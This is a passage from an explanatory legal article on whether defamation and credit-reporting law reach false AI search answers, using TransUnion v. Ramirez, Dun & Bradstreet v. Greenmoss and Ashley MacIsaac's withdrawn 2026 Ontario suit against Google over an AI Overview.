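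Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people with similar alerts. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court had to decide which of them had suffered a real injury, which federal courts require before they can hear a claim. It compared their situation with defamation, which requires that an accusation reach someone other than its subject. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the alerts, but the other 6,332 could not, because no business had received their reports during the period in question.

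TransUnion argued that the alerts were not false because they called people only a "potential match". The court replied that being labelled a potential terrorist causes much the same kind of harm as being labelled a terrorist. The hedge did not remove the danger to the customer, because a dealer who reads such an alert can avoid all risk by turning the customer away and has little reason to investigate.

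The case is a reason for caution about hedges in AI answers, even those that express doubt about identity, because they help only readers who are willing and able to check. It doesn't establish that every hedged AI answer is defamatory, because the court was deciding who could sue under the credit reporting law and used defamation as a comparison.

The Act itself may not apply to AI search. It protects individuals, so Wolf River could not use it. It also applies to businesses that regularly gather or evaluate information about people to supply reports for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters, usually for a fee. A general search engine doesn't obviously do that, even if a landlord uses it to look up a tenant. The purpose of the service matters. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had sold profiles to recruiters without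 following the Act. An AI tool advertised by its maker for screening tenants or job applicants would face a similar risk.

Companies have to rely on ordinary defamation law, which the Supreme Court applied to a similar mix-up in Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985). A credit agency told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building firm, had filed for bankruptcy, because a teenage employee had attributed a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy to the firm. The Court upheld $350,000 in damages without proof of actual malice, because a confidential report to five businesses was not a matter of public concern. An AI answer about a state lawsuit probably is a matter of public concern, so a company in Wolf River's position has good reason to document each cancelled contract.

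### MacIsaac and Canadian law

Canadian law is more favourable to plaintiffs. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the American actual malice rule in 1995 and set out the test in Grant v. Torstar (2009). The table compares the main requirements for written statements.

| | US private plaintiff | US public figure | Canadian plaintiff outside Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Usually negligence | Actual malice | Not required for the basic claim |
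| Truth or falsity | Plaintiff usually proves falsity | Plaintiff proves falsity | Defendant proves truth |
| Damage | Often needs proof of loss | Courts may presume it once the plaintiff proves actual malice | Courts presume it |

A defamation plaintiff in Canada has to show only that the words would lower their reputation, referred to them, and reached at least one other person. The defendant can then try to prove that the words were true or rely on another defence, such as having distributed someone else's words without knowing they were defamatory. In a case about an AI Overview, much would depend on whether the court saw Google as the author or only as a distributor. Courts in Munich and Berlin disagreed on the same question.

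MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, after an AI Overview allegedly described him as a convicted sex offender. He alleged defective design as well as defamation, and claimed that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that the feature was imperfect and could return untrue information (The Canadian Press, *Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files lawsuit against Google*, 2026). The design claim treats the overview as a faulty product and not only as a publication, which might have given him another way to hold Google liable if a court had decided that Google was not the author of the text.

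The theory is weak in that form because every AI system is imperfect, and the court in Walters would not accept that releasing one is negligent in itself. It would be stronger if the plaintiff identified a safer design, such as one that checks whether a cited page about a sex offender concerns the same man. Canadian courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which could have included the fee for a cancelled concert.

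The notice that ended the suit in July 2026 gives no reason, and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it, according to Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.
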